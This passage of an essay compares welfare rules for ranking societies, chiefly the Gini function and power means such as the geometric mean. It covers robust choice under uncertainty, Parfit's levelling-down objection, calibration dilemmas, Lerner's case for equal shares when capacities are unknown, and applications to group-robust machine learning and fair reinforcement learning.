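These games correspond to three theories of choice under uncertainty, with states of the world in place of people. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, the adversary picks probabilities freely from a fixed set. *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) lets him pick any probabilities but adds a penalty c(π) to the chooser's expected utility. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced the special case θ × KL(π‖w), and Strzalecki later gave axioms for it. *Ambiguity through confidence functions* (Chateauneuf and Faro, 2009) divides expected utility by the chooser's confidence in the probabilities, a number between 0 and 1. In the game for the geometric mean, the weights (16/21, 4/21, 1/21) give an expected utility of 16/7, and dividing by her confidence in them, 4/7, gives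 4.

A fixed set of weights is a special case of both other theories. The first reduces to it when the penalty is zero for weights in the set and infinite for all others, and the second when confidence is 1 inside the set and 0 outside it.

The three differ in how the adversary reacts when everyone's utility changes. The table lists his weights for A when each weight must lie between 1/6 and 2/3, when he faces the additive price with θ = 10, and when he faces the multiplicative price for the geometric mean.

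| | A | Everyone gains ten | Everyone's utility divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 |
| Additive price | 0.51, 0.38, 0.11 | 0.51, 0.38, 0.11 | 0.35, 0.34, 0.30 |
| Multiplicative price | 0.76, 0.19, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.36, 0.19 | 0.76, 0.19, 0.05 |

When the gaps between people's utilities are small compared with θ, the additive penalty outweighs what the adversary would gain from large distortions of the weights. Under the multiplicative penalty, the distortion depends on how large the gaps are relative to the utilities themselves, so the adversary distorts the weights less when everyone's utility rises by the same amount.

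Chateauneuf and Faro designed their theory to allow this second reaction. In their example, someone is indifferent between (1, 4) and (2, 2). Averaging each with a sure 2 gives (1.5, 3) and (2, 2). Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms require her to remain indifferent, but she might prefer (1.5, 3) because the sure amount makes the uncertainty easier to bear. The geometric mean produces these preferences. It gives both options a value of 2 before the averaging, and values of about 2.12 and 2 afterward. Applied to society, the example implies that a given inequality matters less when people have more to fall back on.

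The theory requires a worst possible outcome, with a utility of zero. Mixing two options with this outcome in the same proportion must leave their ranking unchanged, which gives scale invariance. The theory also limits how much an equal gain for everyone can be worth. Power means with negative p satisfy this limit because the price of distorting the weights has a ceiling, but the geometric mean and power means with p between 0 and 1 do not. The geometric mean is therefore a limiting case of the theory, although its formula is still correct.

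Any rule that their theory covers can be written as a worst case in which distorting the weights has a price. The most confidence the planner could have in weights π is the lowest ratio, across all possible options, of the π-weighted average to the rule's value. Even a rule that takes the worst case over a fixed set of weights can be written this way. Suppose there are two people and each weight must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. We could also let the adversary give the first person a weight of only 0.2, but double the planner's payoff when he does. Her choices would stay the same because he would never gain from doing so. The existence of a price is therefore no evidence for the power means in particular.

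Whether the rule is a power mean depends on the penalty. *On the Confidence Preferences Model* (Chateauneuf and Faro, 2011) also considers a multiplicative penalty based on relative entropy, but with π and w in the opposite order from the one that yields the geometric mean. Putting all the weight on one of three people then carries a penalty factor of only 3. If the planner considers every π, A is worth about 2.81, and the rule isn't a power mean.

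Separability singles out the power means, as in the theorem of Debreu and Gorman. Skiadas (2013), in *Scale-invariant uncertainty-averse preferences and source-dependent constant relative risk aversion*, finds a similar result for choice under uncertainty. Scale invariance alone allows a broad class of cautious preferences. Adding separability for bets with unknown odds narrows the class to power functions and logarithms, though the chooser may be less averse to known risks than to unknown ones.

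### Distrust or dislike of risk

Someone who trusted the shares w completely could rank fixed societies in the same way as a planner who uses one of these penalties for distorting them, even though using a penalty seems to express distrust. QuantEcon makes this point about the exponential rule, which also describes a chooser who knows the odds and is more averse to risk than her utilities alone would imply. Similarly, the geometric mean gives the same ranking as a chooser who knows the odds and has logarithmic payoffs.

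The geometric mean is a poor model of people who dislike unknown odds. *Cobb-Douglas preferences under uncertainty* (Faro, 2013) shows that its main axiom, strong homotheticity, conflicts with the usual preferences about Ellsberg's urns. Under this axiom, multiplying the payoffs in each state by that state's own positive number never changes a ranking. For a society, this means that rescaling one person's utilities alone doesn't change the ranking. Dividing the third person's utilities by ten changed which option had the higher average from A to B, but the geometric mean is higher in B both before and after. Someone who doubts that we can compare units of utility between people may find this attractive, provided she thinks that everyone's zero means the same thing.

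The two kinds of planner disagree when they can toss a coin. Suppose two people have equal shares, and a coin decides between utilities of (1, 16) and (16, 1). The planner who faces the price has a payoff that is linear in utility. If the adversary must choose his weights before the coin lands, she considers only each person's expected utility, which is 8.5, so the toss is worth 8.5 to her. With logarithmic payoffs and no price, the toss is worth only 4, because each result has a geometric mean of 4. The price therefore leads to ex ante evaluation and the concave payoff to ex post evaluation, although the two planners agree about every society whose utilities are certain.

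### Two kinds of veto

Michaeli, in *On Measuring Welfare ‘Behind a Veil of Ignorance’*, derives both the minimum and the geometric mean without an adversary who picks weights. His numbers are incomes, and his chooser behind the veil knows the chances of each income. What he leaves open is her attitude to risk. Instead of choosing one utility function for her, he imagines a society whose members represent every function that meets four conditions:

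- More income is always better.
- The member is averse to risk.
- Her relative risk aversion, which measures how reluctant she is to gamble a given proportion of her income, never falls as her income rises.
- Her utility falls without limit as income approaches zero, so she will never accept any chance of having nothing.

Each member chooses an income distribution instead of a guaranteed income if it gives her a higher expected utility. If the incomes in A are equally likely and the guaranteed income is 3, a member whose utility is the logarithm of income accepts A, because she values it the same as a guaranteed income of 4, its geometric mean. A member whose utility is minus one divided by income rejects A, because she values it the same as a guaranteed income of 2.29, its harmonic mean.

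If every member has a veto, society accepts a distribution only when all members do. Members' risk aversion has no upper limit, so at any guaranteed income above 1, some member is cautious enough to refuse A. Society ranks distributions by the highest guaranteed income at which it accepts them, which yields the maximin rule.

If every member can instead veto rejection, society rejects a distribution only when all of them do. The last member to reject A is the one least averse to risk, whose utility function is logarithmic. Michaeli's proof of this relies on the last two conditions. If utility falls without limit as income approaches zero, relative risk aversion must be at least 1 near zero, and since it never falls as income rises, it is at least 1 everywhere. It is exactly 1 for the logarithm. Society therefore rejects A once the guaranteed income reaches 4, and ranks distributions by their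 geometric means.

Both vetoes rank B above A. They rank B and (1, 8, 27) differently, because (1, 8, 27) has a lower minimum than B (1 against 2) but a higher geometric mean (6 against 4.48).

The minimum is a worst case, since no member thinks A is worth less than a sure 1, while the geometric mean is a best case, since it is the highest sure income that any member would consider equal to A. Someone who agrees with Buchak that we should defer to cautious people when choosing for strangers has a reason to let members veto acceptance, but no obvious reason to let them veto rejection.

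The geometric mean also depends heavily on who belongs to the society. If we admitted a member whose utility is the square root of income, which is finite at zero, society would keep tolerating A until the guaranteed income reached 5.44. If we admitted every risk-averse person, the limit would be the average, 7. Michaeli reports in the published version (2020) that the maximin result still holds under this last extension and that the geometric mean is less robust.

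The fourth condition may exclude many real people. Michaeli cites estimates by Cohen and Einav (2007) that put average relative risk aversion at 97.22 but the median at 0.37. Someone whose risk aversion stayed at 0.37 whatever her income would not belong to his society, so she would have no veto.

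## Ranks against levels: what the Gini function and the power means each count as unfair

The standard Gini function and the geometric mean reflect different views of fairness. Both rank B above A, but they rank some other pairs of societies differently. In a society of two, the standard Gini function gives the worse-off person a weight of ¾ and the better-off person a weight of ¼.

### Ten more for everyone

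Suppose two people can have (4, 4) or (1, 9). The Gini values are 4 and 3, and so are the geometric means, so both rules favour equality. If everyone has ten more, the options are (14, 14) and (11, 19). The Gini values are now 14 and 13, so the Gini rule still favours equality. But the geometric mean of (11, 19) is 14.46, so a planner who uses the geometric mean switches to the unequal option. She would switch whenever everyone had more than 3.5 extra.

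With two people, the Gini value is the average minus a quarter of the gap between them. A gap of 8 always puts welfare 2 units below the average, however well off the two people are. Under the geometric mean, the same gap puts welfare 2 units below the average when the worse-off person has 1, but only about half a unit below when she has 11. The geometric mean therefore mostly penalizes someone having very little, rather than the gap itself.

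Mongin and Pivato's distinction between relative and absolute deprivation fits these two attitudes well. If the ten units lift the worse-off person out of misery, it seems right for the case for equality to weaken. A defender of the Gini function can answer that the worse-off person still has 8 less than somebody with no better claim, and that this gap was her complaint.

### A bystander

Suppose the first two people can have utilities of either (4, 13) or (6, 8), while a third person's utility is the same either way. Choosing (6, 8) gives the first person two more units and the second person five fewer.

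The geometric mean is higher for (4, 13), because 4 × 13 is 52 and 6 × 8 is 48, and multiplying both by the third person's positive utility doesn't change which is larger. The standard Gini function isn't separable, so her utility can reverse the choice. If she has 1, the other two have weights of 3/9 and 1/9, so the gain of 2 counts for 6/9, the loss of 5 counts for 5/9, and the planner picks (6, 8). If she has 100, their weights are 5/9 and 3/9, so the gain counts for 10/9, the loss counts for 15/9, and the planner picks (4, 13). The choice switches when her utility passes 10.5.

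The switch happens because the Gini value for three people is the average minus one ninth of the sum of the three gaps between them. Choosing (6, 8) lowers the average by 1. When the third person has 1, it also reduces the sum of the gaps from 24 to 14, which adds 10/9 and more than makes up for the lower average. When she has 100, the sum falls only from 192 to 188, because the second person's loss leaves him further behind her, and this adds just 4/9. Someone who thinks unfairness is a relation between people would expect the third person to matter.

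The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) presents the main objection to this, which began as an argument against average utilitarianism. How well the ancient Egyptians lived affects the average of all lives, but research on ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether we should have children now. Similarly, if our third person lived in ancient Egypt, a Gini planner might have to find out how well off that person was before choosing between (4, 13) and (6, 8). There is also no simple rule for how that person's level affects the choice. In the encyclopedia's example, the weights are in the proportion 3 : 2 : 1 and the choice is between (50, 100) and (54, 90). The more equal option wins if the bystander has 70 and loses if she has 10.

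Larry Temkin, who defends egalitarianism, accepts that bystanders matter. He imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose people would benefit from it. These people are much better off than everyone on other planets in one case and much worse off in another, but their own level and the benefit to them are the same in both. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more in the second case. One reply is that the benefit matters equally in both, and that in the first case we merely regret that the asteroid can't go to someone who needs it more. This explains the regret, but anyone who gives this reply has to deny that the travellers should sacrifice more in the second case.

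### Equality or priority

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit uses altitude to illustrate his distinction between valuing equality and giving priority to the badly off. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. On the priority view, benefits to badly off people likewise matter more whether or not anyone else is better off.

He also describes a world whose two halves have never heard of each other. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 145. The standard Gini function values the unequal world at 125 and the geometric mean values it at 141.4, so both favour 145 for everyone. But the two functions naturally go with different reasons. The egalitarian has to say that a gap is bad even between people who can't know of it, and may then, as Parfit points out, also have to regret that Inca peasants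 were worse off than we are. The prioritarian says only that half of the people are at 100, where benefits matter more.

An egalitarian who thought this went too far might care only about inequality within a community. She would apply the Gini function to each half of the world separately, getting 100 and 200. If she then averaged these values, she would get 150, which is more than 145, and choose the unequal world. So a Gini planner has to decide where her society ends, and that decision can determine which world she chooses. A geometric planner gets 141.4 whether she takes the geometric mean of the whole world at once or of each half first.

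Choosing between the Gini function and the power means does not settle whether someone is an egalitarian or a prioritarian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any continuous ranking that looks only at well-being, treats people alike, rewards gains and satisfies the strict Pigou–Dalton principle can be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. For A, total well-being is 21, and subtracting an inequality of 9 gives 12, which is three times the geometric mean. Someone who hates inequality could therefore use the geometric mean. Buchak, meanwhile, defends the Gini function as a kind of priority for the relatively worse off.

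A view on which only absolute levels matter can't explain why the Gini function's choice between (4, 13) and (6, 8) should depend on whether a bystander has 10 or 11. And an egalitarian who uses the geometric mean needs a measure of inequality on which bystanders never affect the comparison, which is surprising in a measure of how people stand relative to one another.

### Levelling down

If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in one way, however we do it. Parfit's example is blinding sighted people without helping anyone who is already blind. Many people find it absurd that this would be better in any way, and Parfit calls their objection the Levelling Down Objection.

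Levelling down counts as a loss under both rules. If everyone in A falls to 1, the Gini value drops from 3.67 to 1 and the geometric mean drops from 4 to 1. The Gini function subtracts something for inequality, but never enough to outweigh a gain to one person. If the best-off person in A rises from 16 to 17, the average goes up by 3/9. Two of the gaps each widen by one unit, which takes away 2/9, so the Gini value rises by 1/9. Among n people, when the best-off person gains, the deduction for wider gaps cancels all but one nth of the rise in the average.

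In a population of a million, a unit for the best-off person counts a millionth as much under the Gini function as under the plain average. The Gini function still rises with every gain, though this may not much reassure an opponent of levelling down. Under the geometric mean, the best-off person's gains also count for less, but how much less depends on her level, not on how many people are below her.

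Parfit (2012) denies that egalitarians escape the objection by holding that levelling down always makes things worse all things considered. A theory can be implausible because of what it says makes outcomes better or worse, even if its overall rankings are acceptable. When everyone in A falls to 1, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.476 to 0. A planner who uses the Gini function because she thinks these gaps are bad has to admit that something good has happened. She doesn't have to admit this if she uses it because she thinks people at lower ranks have stronger claims, since nobody's claim has been met. The same goes for the geometric mean, because Atkinson's index also falls to zero. A social welfare function is only a ranking, so the objection can count against someone's reasons for adopting it without counting against the function.

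Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. He thinks the objection gets its force from the principle that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Suppose a woman can conceive a child now whose life would be barely worth living, or wait two months and have a different child who would be happy. Waiting seems better even though it is better for neither child. If she waits, the first child never exists, and if she doesn't, there is no second child for whom things are worse. So the principle looks false. But opponents of egalitarianism can give up the principle and still say that nothing good comes of blinding the sighted to make everyone equal. I think most of the objection's appeal came from that judgment.

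### What a transfer may cost

At (1, 16), a geometric planner accepts a small transfer in which the richer person loses up to 16 times what the poorer one gains, while the Gini planner accepts a loss of up to three times the gain. At (15, 16), the geometric planner's limit is 1.07 and the Gini planner's is still 3. The limits are equal when one person has exactly three times as much as the other, so the geometric planner accepts a larger loss for the same gain than the Gini planner when the ratio is above three, and a smaller loss when it is below three.

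The figure of 16 is correct only for very small transfers. To raise the poorer person from 1 to 2, the geometric planner would take at most 8 from the richer one, because (2, 8) has the same product as (1, 16). The Gini planner's limit for that transfer is still 3.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, ask how much income we may take from one person, Ana, if this makes another, Ben, enormously rich. If both start at 4, the geometric mean is also 4 at (1, 16), (0.1, 160) and (0.01, 1600), so it protects no income above zero for Ana. The Gini function allows her to lose everything sooner, once Ben has 16.

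Fleurbaey and Zambrano find it hard to defend giving up all of one's income for the sake of a billionaire, although economists often use values of p that permit it. A power mean with p below 0 never permits it. Ana keeps at least a fraction 2^(1/p) of what she started with, however much Ben gains, which is half for p = −1 and about 71 per cent for p = −2. There is no such minimum under a Gini function that gives the better-off person a positive weight. His gains are weighed against her losses at a constant rate, so a large enough gain to him will always outweigh the loss of everything she has.

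Surveys in which people choose between more equal and richer distributions suggest an average p of roughly −2. Fleurbaey and Zambrano expect that asking people about Ana would produce even more aversion to inequality. They also think poor people should keep a larger share of what they have than rich people, and they propose rules that ensure this. With a floor of 1, one of these rules protects 2 of a poor person's 4 but only 10 of a rich person's 100. Such rules are not scale-invariant, so they are not power means.

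### Zeros and units

Suppose three people can have (0, 100, 100) or (1, 1, 1). The geometric means are 0 and 1, so the geometric planner takes 99 units from each of two people to give one unit to the third. The Gini values are 44.4 and 1, so the Gini planner chooses the first option. If we set zero one unit lower, the options become (1, 101, 101) and (2, 2, 2), with geometric means of 21.7 and 2, and the geometric planner's choice reverses. She therefore needs to know exactly where zero is. Adding a bystander at exactly zero also leaves her unable to rank (4, 13) against (6, 8), because both products become zero.

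The Gini function has no such trouble with zero and can also handle negative utilities, but it requires a common unit for everyone's utilities. The Gini values of (2, 3) and (1, 5) are 2.25 and 2. If we double the second person's numbers, we get (2, 6) and (1, 10), with values of 3 and 3.25, so the ranking reverses. The geometric mean favours the first option both times, because its product is larger (6 against 5, then 12 against 10).

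The geometric mean is the only power mean whose rankings are unaffected by rescaling one person's utilities in this way. But it considers only proportional changes, so raising someone from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising someone else from 50 to 100. If the units are comparable, the second person gains fifty times as much, and treating the two improvements as equal requires a strong view about priority for the worse off.

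### Small inequalities and large ones

Nebel and Stefánsson (2022) show in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* that a planner who chooses p, or a list of weights, to fit her judgments about small inequalities can commit herself to very extreme judgments about large ones.

They begin with rules that add up a separate term for each person, where an extra unit never counts for more when its recipient is better off. Suppose that, at every level w, a planner prefers two people at w to one at w − 0.5 and the other at w + 1. Then she must value the unit from 100 to 101 less than the half unit from 99.5 to 100. She must also value the unit from 101 to 102 less than the half unit from 100.5 to 101, which is worth at most half as much as the whole unit from 100 to 101. Each further unit is likewise worth less than half the one before. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, all the units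 above 100 together are worth less than twice the half unit from 99.5 to 100, and so less than the unit from 99 to 100. The planner must therefore refuse to take one unit from a person at 100 even if somebody else at 100 would gain a trillion.

Her first preference may have been too egalitarian, as it gave up half a unit of total utility each time. Suppose instead that she gives up only a tenth of a unit, preferring (w, w) to (w − 0.9, w + 1) at every level. Nebel and Stefánsson show that she must then prefer (w, w) to an outcome in which one person loses 8 units, however much the other gains.

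A prioritarian will naturally say that small inequalities stop mattering when people are very well off. The geometric mean, for example, favours (w, w) over (w − 0.9, w + 1) only when w is below 9. But this reply helps less than one might hope. Suppose a planner who adds up a separate term for each person prefers (w, w) to (w − 0.75, w + 1) only for levels up to 100. She must still prefer everyone at 75 to a society with half at 55 and half at 1.67 million.

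Scale invariance makes things worse for the power means, because one judgment at one level fixes the planner's attitude at all of them. Nebel and Stefánsson think it reasonable to prefer (50, 50) to (49.1, 51). The geometric mean ranks these the other way, and a power mean ranks (50, 50) higher only if p is below about −4.55. With such a p, the formula for what Ana keeps implies that if two people start at 50, no gain to one can justify the other falling below about 42.9. So the planner must also prefer (50, 50) to a society where one person has 42, however much the other has.

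The Gini function avoids this problem in a society of two. If a planner prefers (w, w) to (w − 0.5, w + 1), the worse-off person's weight must be more than twice the other's. This implies only that the planner, starting from (w, w), would also refuse to take 8 units from one person to give 16 to the other. With more people, however, the Gini function has its own calibration problem.

Suppose 10,000 people are ranked by utility, and for any two neighbours in the ranking there is some case in which the planner would rather have both at w than one at w − 0.9 and the other at w + 1, with nobody else's utility or rank affected. Under the Gini function, each person's weight must then be less than 0.9 times the weight of the person ranked just below. Over 5,000 ranks these factors multiply to less than 0.9^5000, so the better-off half has almost no weight. The planner must prefer everyone at w to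 a society where half the people lose 2 units and the other half gain 10^229. Even if she has these preferences only about the worst-off tenth, she must refuse to take 2 units from each of them to give everyone else 10^43.

The standard Gini weights don't lead to this result, because a planner who uses them lacks the preferences that produce it. The weights of the tenth and eleventh people from the top are in the ratio 19 to 21, which is already above 0.9, so from there down she prefers the small inequality between neighbours. Nebel and Stefánsson find it strange to care about small inequalities only among the very best off, and it is certainly the opposite of what most egalitarians have in mind. At large stakes the standard function looks moderate, since it lets half of an equal population lose 2 units each if the other half gain more than 6.

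### Which judgment to give up

A Gini planner with steeper weights refuses to give half the population 10^229 units if the other half would lose 2 units each. She might defend this by saying that the resulting inequality would be monstrous, but she would count the same gain as an improvement if the other half lost nothing, even though the result would be about as unequal. Nebel and Stefánsson doubt that she can say both that no inequality is bad enough to outweigh such a gain and that a loss of 2 units each is enough to make the change worse overall.

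Abandoning the Gini form doesn't automatically help. Nicholas Rescher proposed subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. Suppose two people are at w and two are at w + 100, and a planner who uses such a rule won't let one of the people at w lose 0.99 so that the other person at w gains 1. She must then weight the standard deviation so heavily that she also prefers four people at w to two at w − 1 and two at w + 1,000,000.

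Utilitarians face the same mathematical problem if they explain their dislike of unequal wealth entirely by saying that extra money does less for the rich. Suppose that whenever two people have equal wealth of up to $100,000 each, a utilitarian would rather leave them equal than let one gain $1,000 while the other loses $500. He must then prefer both having $75,000 to one having $67,000 and the other $17 trillion.

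If we stop trusting intuitions about such numbers because nobody can imagine 10^229 units of well-being, we also lose the usual way of choosing p or the weights. Parfit said that to decide how much priority the worse off should have, "we must simply use our judgement", and the same doubts apply to that judgment.

Nebel and Stefánsson hope that someone will find a better theory but are rather pessimistic. If nobody does, they lean towards giving up the small-stakes preferences and accepting utilitarianism. They think that someone who is comfortable with the extreme verdicts might as well adopt leximin. Stefánsson's 2021 lecture *Should welfare equality be a global priority?* gives the example of a generation that could make a small sacrifice to invest for a later one. Most people presumably want it to invest, provided it would still live well. Prioritarians and egalitarians who agree may have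 to tolerate small inequalities that they would have liked to reject.

But the extreme verdicts may not all be mistakes. Nebel and Stefánsson regard it as unreasonable that some modest loss to one person outweighs any gain to another, while Fleurbaey and Zambrano recommend this as protection. Much of the disagreement comes from their examples. Ana's income may be low to start with, and it seems wrong to take half of it to benefit a billionaire. The case for protecting someone is much weaker when she drops from 5,000 to 4,925 and still has a wonderful life. A power mean treats these cases alike if the proportional losses are the same, and a Gini function does so if the ranks are the same. Fleurbaey and Zambrano also acknowledge that loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, may make Ana's sacrifice look worse. If that explains most of our reaction to her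 case, the reaction is weaker evidence about what fairness requires.

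## When the ignorance is real: unknown capacities and unknown group sizes

A utilitarian who thinks that large enough gains to Ben could justify ruining Ana may still want to divide money equally between them, because she may not know which of them would benefit more from it. She really lacks this information, rather than imagining that she lacks it behind a veil of ignorance, and we can ask what she would do if she had it.

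### Equal shares for people one can't tell apart

The economist Abba Lerner made this case for equality in *The Economics of Control* (1944). Suppose a planner has a fixed sum to divide between two people. Each person's utility depends only on her own share, and an extra unit never adds more to it than the previous unit did. One person has utility function u and the other has v. The planner knows both functions but not who has which, and considers the two possibilities equally likely.

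Let m be half the sum. If she gives one person m + d and the other m − d, total utility is either

u(m + d) + v(m − d) or v(m + d) + u(m − d).

The expected total is the average of these, which we can rearrange as

½[u(m + d) + u(m − d)] + ½[v(m + d) + v(m − d)].

Since u is concave, the average of u(m + d) and u(m − d) is never more than u(m), and the same goes for v. The expected total is therefore at most u(m) + v(m), which is the total that equal shares give no matter who has which function.

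A planner who doubts that the chances are equal can judge each division by its worst case instead. The lower of the two possible totals can't exceed their average, so it is also at most u(m) + v(m), and equal shares are again best. Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, sets out Amartya Sen's more general versions of both results. They hold for any number of people, and the planner can replace the sum of utilities with any concave welfare function that treats people alike and never falls when somebody gains.

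Suppose a planner has 100 units to divide between two people, whose utility functions are √x and 2√x. If she knew which person was which, she would give 20 units to the person with √x and 80 to the other, for a total utility of 22.4. If she gets them the wrong way round, the total is only 17.9. Equal shares give 21.2 either way. Compared with equal shares, the 20/80 split therefore raises the total by little more than 1 if she guesses correctly and lowers it by more than 3 if she doesn't, so she would have to be about 74 per cent sure of her guess before the split had a higher expected total.

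A weaker hunch still justifies a smaller departure from equality. If she is 60 per cent sure who has 2√x, she maximises the expected total by giving the likelier person about 57 units and the other 43, but this raises the total only from 21.21 under an equal split to 21.26.

### Doubts about the equal chances

Lerner's critics objected to his assumption of equal chances, much as Harsanyi's critics objected to his. Ian Little wrote in 1950, "From complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow."

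Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, had already shown how to do without them. He assumes that if incomes were unequal, they would be unrelated to people's capacity to enjoy income. If we could sort people into classes whose members all have the same utility function, each class would then have the same average income. Within a class, moving a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one raises total utility, so the total is highest when everyone has the average income. This proof relies on a claim about the world rather than about the planner's beliefs, and that claim might be false. If people who benefit more from money also work harder to get it, high incomes go disproportionately to those who benefit most, and equalising incomes could lower total utility.

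A further difficulty is that the planner's division affects how much people work, and therefore how much there is to divide. According to Friedman, Lerner accepted this and concluded that the planner would have to balance equality against incentives to produce.

Stewart keeps the assumption of ignorance but represents it by the set of all probability distributions over who has which function. The planner's choice then depends on her rule for choosing with a set of distributions. If she picks the division whose lowest expected total is highest, she is again planning for the worst case and divides equally. But the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, which allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. This rule allows equal shares, because they are best when each person is equally likely to have either function. In the example with √x and 2√x,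 however, it also allows every division between 20/80 and 80/20.

Stewart gives a more extreme example, in which the functions are x and √x and the planner has $100. Giving one person $99.75 and the other 25 cents produces a total of 100.25 if she guesses right and 10.24 if she guesses wrong, while equal shares produce 57.07. Levi's rule permits both divisions, and a planner who goes by the best case would reject equal shares. So Little was wrong to think that nothing follows from complete ignorance, but only sufficiently cautious planners must choose equality. Stewart notes that the lopsided division may lead some readers to doubt that a choice is fair just because it is reasonable to make in ignorance.

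The worst-case rule also stops producing equal shares once the evidence rules out even odds. If the planner thinks the chance that a particular person has 2√x is between 40 and 90 per cent, she still divides equally under the rule, because her range includes 50 per cent. If the range is 60 to 90 per cent, she acts as if the chance were 60 per cent and gives that person 57 units.

### A Gini function of resources

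Now suppose that utility rises in a straight line. Three people get 5, 3 and 1 units of utility from each unit of resources, and the planner doesn't know who is who. If their shares are 20, 30 and 50, the worst case is that the person with the smallest share has the greatest capacity:

5 × 20 + 3 × 30 + 1 × 50 = 240.

The same argument produced the Gini function, with weights in place of capacities. Dividing the worst-case total by 9 gives 26.7, the standard Gini function's value for the three shares. Equal shares would raise the worst-case total to 300.

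Unknown capacities, unlike unknown group sizes, give a reason for unequal weights even when each entry is one person. A cautious utilitarian who believed that three people's capacities were in the ratio 5:3:1, but didn't know which person had which capacity, would rank income distributions exactly as the standard Gini function does.

But the planner's weights apply to resources, and she still counts every unit of utility equally. In the worst case for shares of 20, 30 and 50, the three people's utilities are 100, 90 and 50. The person with the smallest share is the best off, and that share gets the largest weight because its holder gains the most utility from each unit. If the planner learned each person's capacity, she would give all 100 units to the person with a capacity of 5, which would produce a total utility of 500 and leave the other two with nothing.

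### What caution costs when group sizes are unknown

A planner may instead know how well each group would do but not how large the groups are. If the true weights are somewhere in her weight set W, the worst-case value of a society is never higher than its true weighted average, because the adversary could have picked the true weights. In *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, Cousins also limits how much lower it can be. The highest true average that the planner could have achieved exceeds the highest worst-case value by at most

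(range of utilities) × (width of W).

To find the width, we take the two weight vectors in W that differ most and add up the differences between their entries.

Suppose W contains every weight vector that gives each of three groups at least 0.1. The vectors (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) are as far apart as any two in W, so the width is 1.4. The utilities in A = (1, 4, 16) and B = (2, 5, 9) range from 1 to 16, so the limit is 15 × 1.4 = 21. Half of this is enough, because the width counts any shift in weight twice, once for the group that gains it and once for the group that loses it. As before, the planner picks B, which guarantees her 3. If the true weights turn out to be (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), B gives her 7.9, but A would have given her 13.3. That is 10.3 above the guarantee, close to the corrected limit of 10.5. Her actual loss from choosing B is 13.3 − 7.9 = 5.4.

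The guarantee applies to the population's average utility. The planner who picks B can be sure the average is at least 3, but the worst-off group has only 2. The planner would welcome a census because it would narrow W and so reduce how much the planner could lose by being cautious.

### Models that meet new populations

A machine-learning developer who deploys one model in several regions can rely on Cousins's guarantee in each. The guarantee also holds if the groups' shares change over time, as long as they stay within W.

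*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example in which patients are grouped by the combination of tests their doctors ordered. Each group's share of the training data reflects past ordering habits, which may change. The paper starts from group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a standard method that minimises the highest expected loss across all possible mixes of groups. The worst mix contains only the group for which the model performs worst, so group DRO applies the maximin rule to harms.

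Suppose an "uneven" model has error rates of 5, 5 and 30 per cent in three groups, and an "even" model has 15, 15 and 20 per cent. Group DRO selects the even model because its worst group has a lower error rate. If the developer knows that each group will make up at least 30 per cent of patients, the average error can be at most 15 per cent for the uneven model and 17 per cent for the even one, so she picks the uneven model.

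These calculations assume that the patients within each group stay the same, as *ProME* (2026) states explicitly. If they change too, the error rates may be wrong. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) therefore lets the adversary change the data within groups as well as the groups' shares. In one experiment, models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the training and test data differed in people's levels of education. Ordinary training, which minimises average loss, gave 8 per cent accuracy in the worst group. Group DRO raised this to 56 per cent and the new method to 61 per cent. The last improvement is no larger than the reported margin of error, so most of the benefit came from protecting the worst group, which both methods do.

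Other recent work uses the same welfare functions where group sizes are not in doubt. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the Gini function because it is simple and satisfies efficiency, impartiality and equity (monotonicity, anonymity and the Pigou–Dalton principle). *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the same three properties and treats the Gini function as the canonical choice, but notes that its method works for any concave welfare function with these properties. The geometric mean also has them when utilities are positive, so these properties don't explain why a developer should care about ranks rather than levels of utility. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) avoids this choice with a method that covers both the Gini and power-mean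 families.

*LEMUR* (2026) trains a system on feedback from teachers who want different things. It reports a Gini value for the best compromise, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 for two teachers, but explicitly leaves open which compromise is fair. *GF-Score* (2026) applies the Gini coefficient to how reliably a classifier resists disturbances on each class of input. Classes have no welfare, so a high coefficient means the classifier is more reliable on some classes than others, which may or may not be unfair to anyone.

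### Finding out who benefits

Lerner's planner divides the money once and never learns whether she guessed well. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, consider a planner who hands out resources repeatedly, such as visits by community health workers, and sees how much each recipient benefits. Nobody gets more than one resource per round, and there may not be enough for everyone. The planner chooses each person's chance of getting one. A person's expected utility is this chance times their average benefit, so utility is again a straight line, with the unknown average benefit as its slope.

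For each person, the planner calculates the highest average benefit that the evidence so far makes plausible. She then chooses the chances that would be best if these optimistic figures were all true, observes the results and updates the figures. Optimism helps her find out what she needs to know, because she learns nothing about people who never receive anything. The adversary would instead have her assume the worst about everyone. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that her total loss, compared with a planner who knew all the averages from the start, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so her average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Simulations with 50 people and up to 256,000 rounds fit this prediction for power means, exponential functions and Gini functions.

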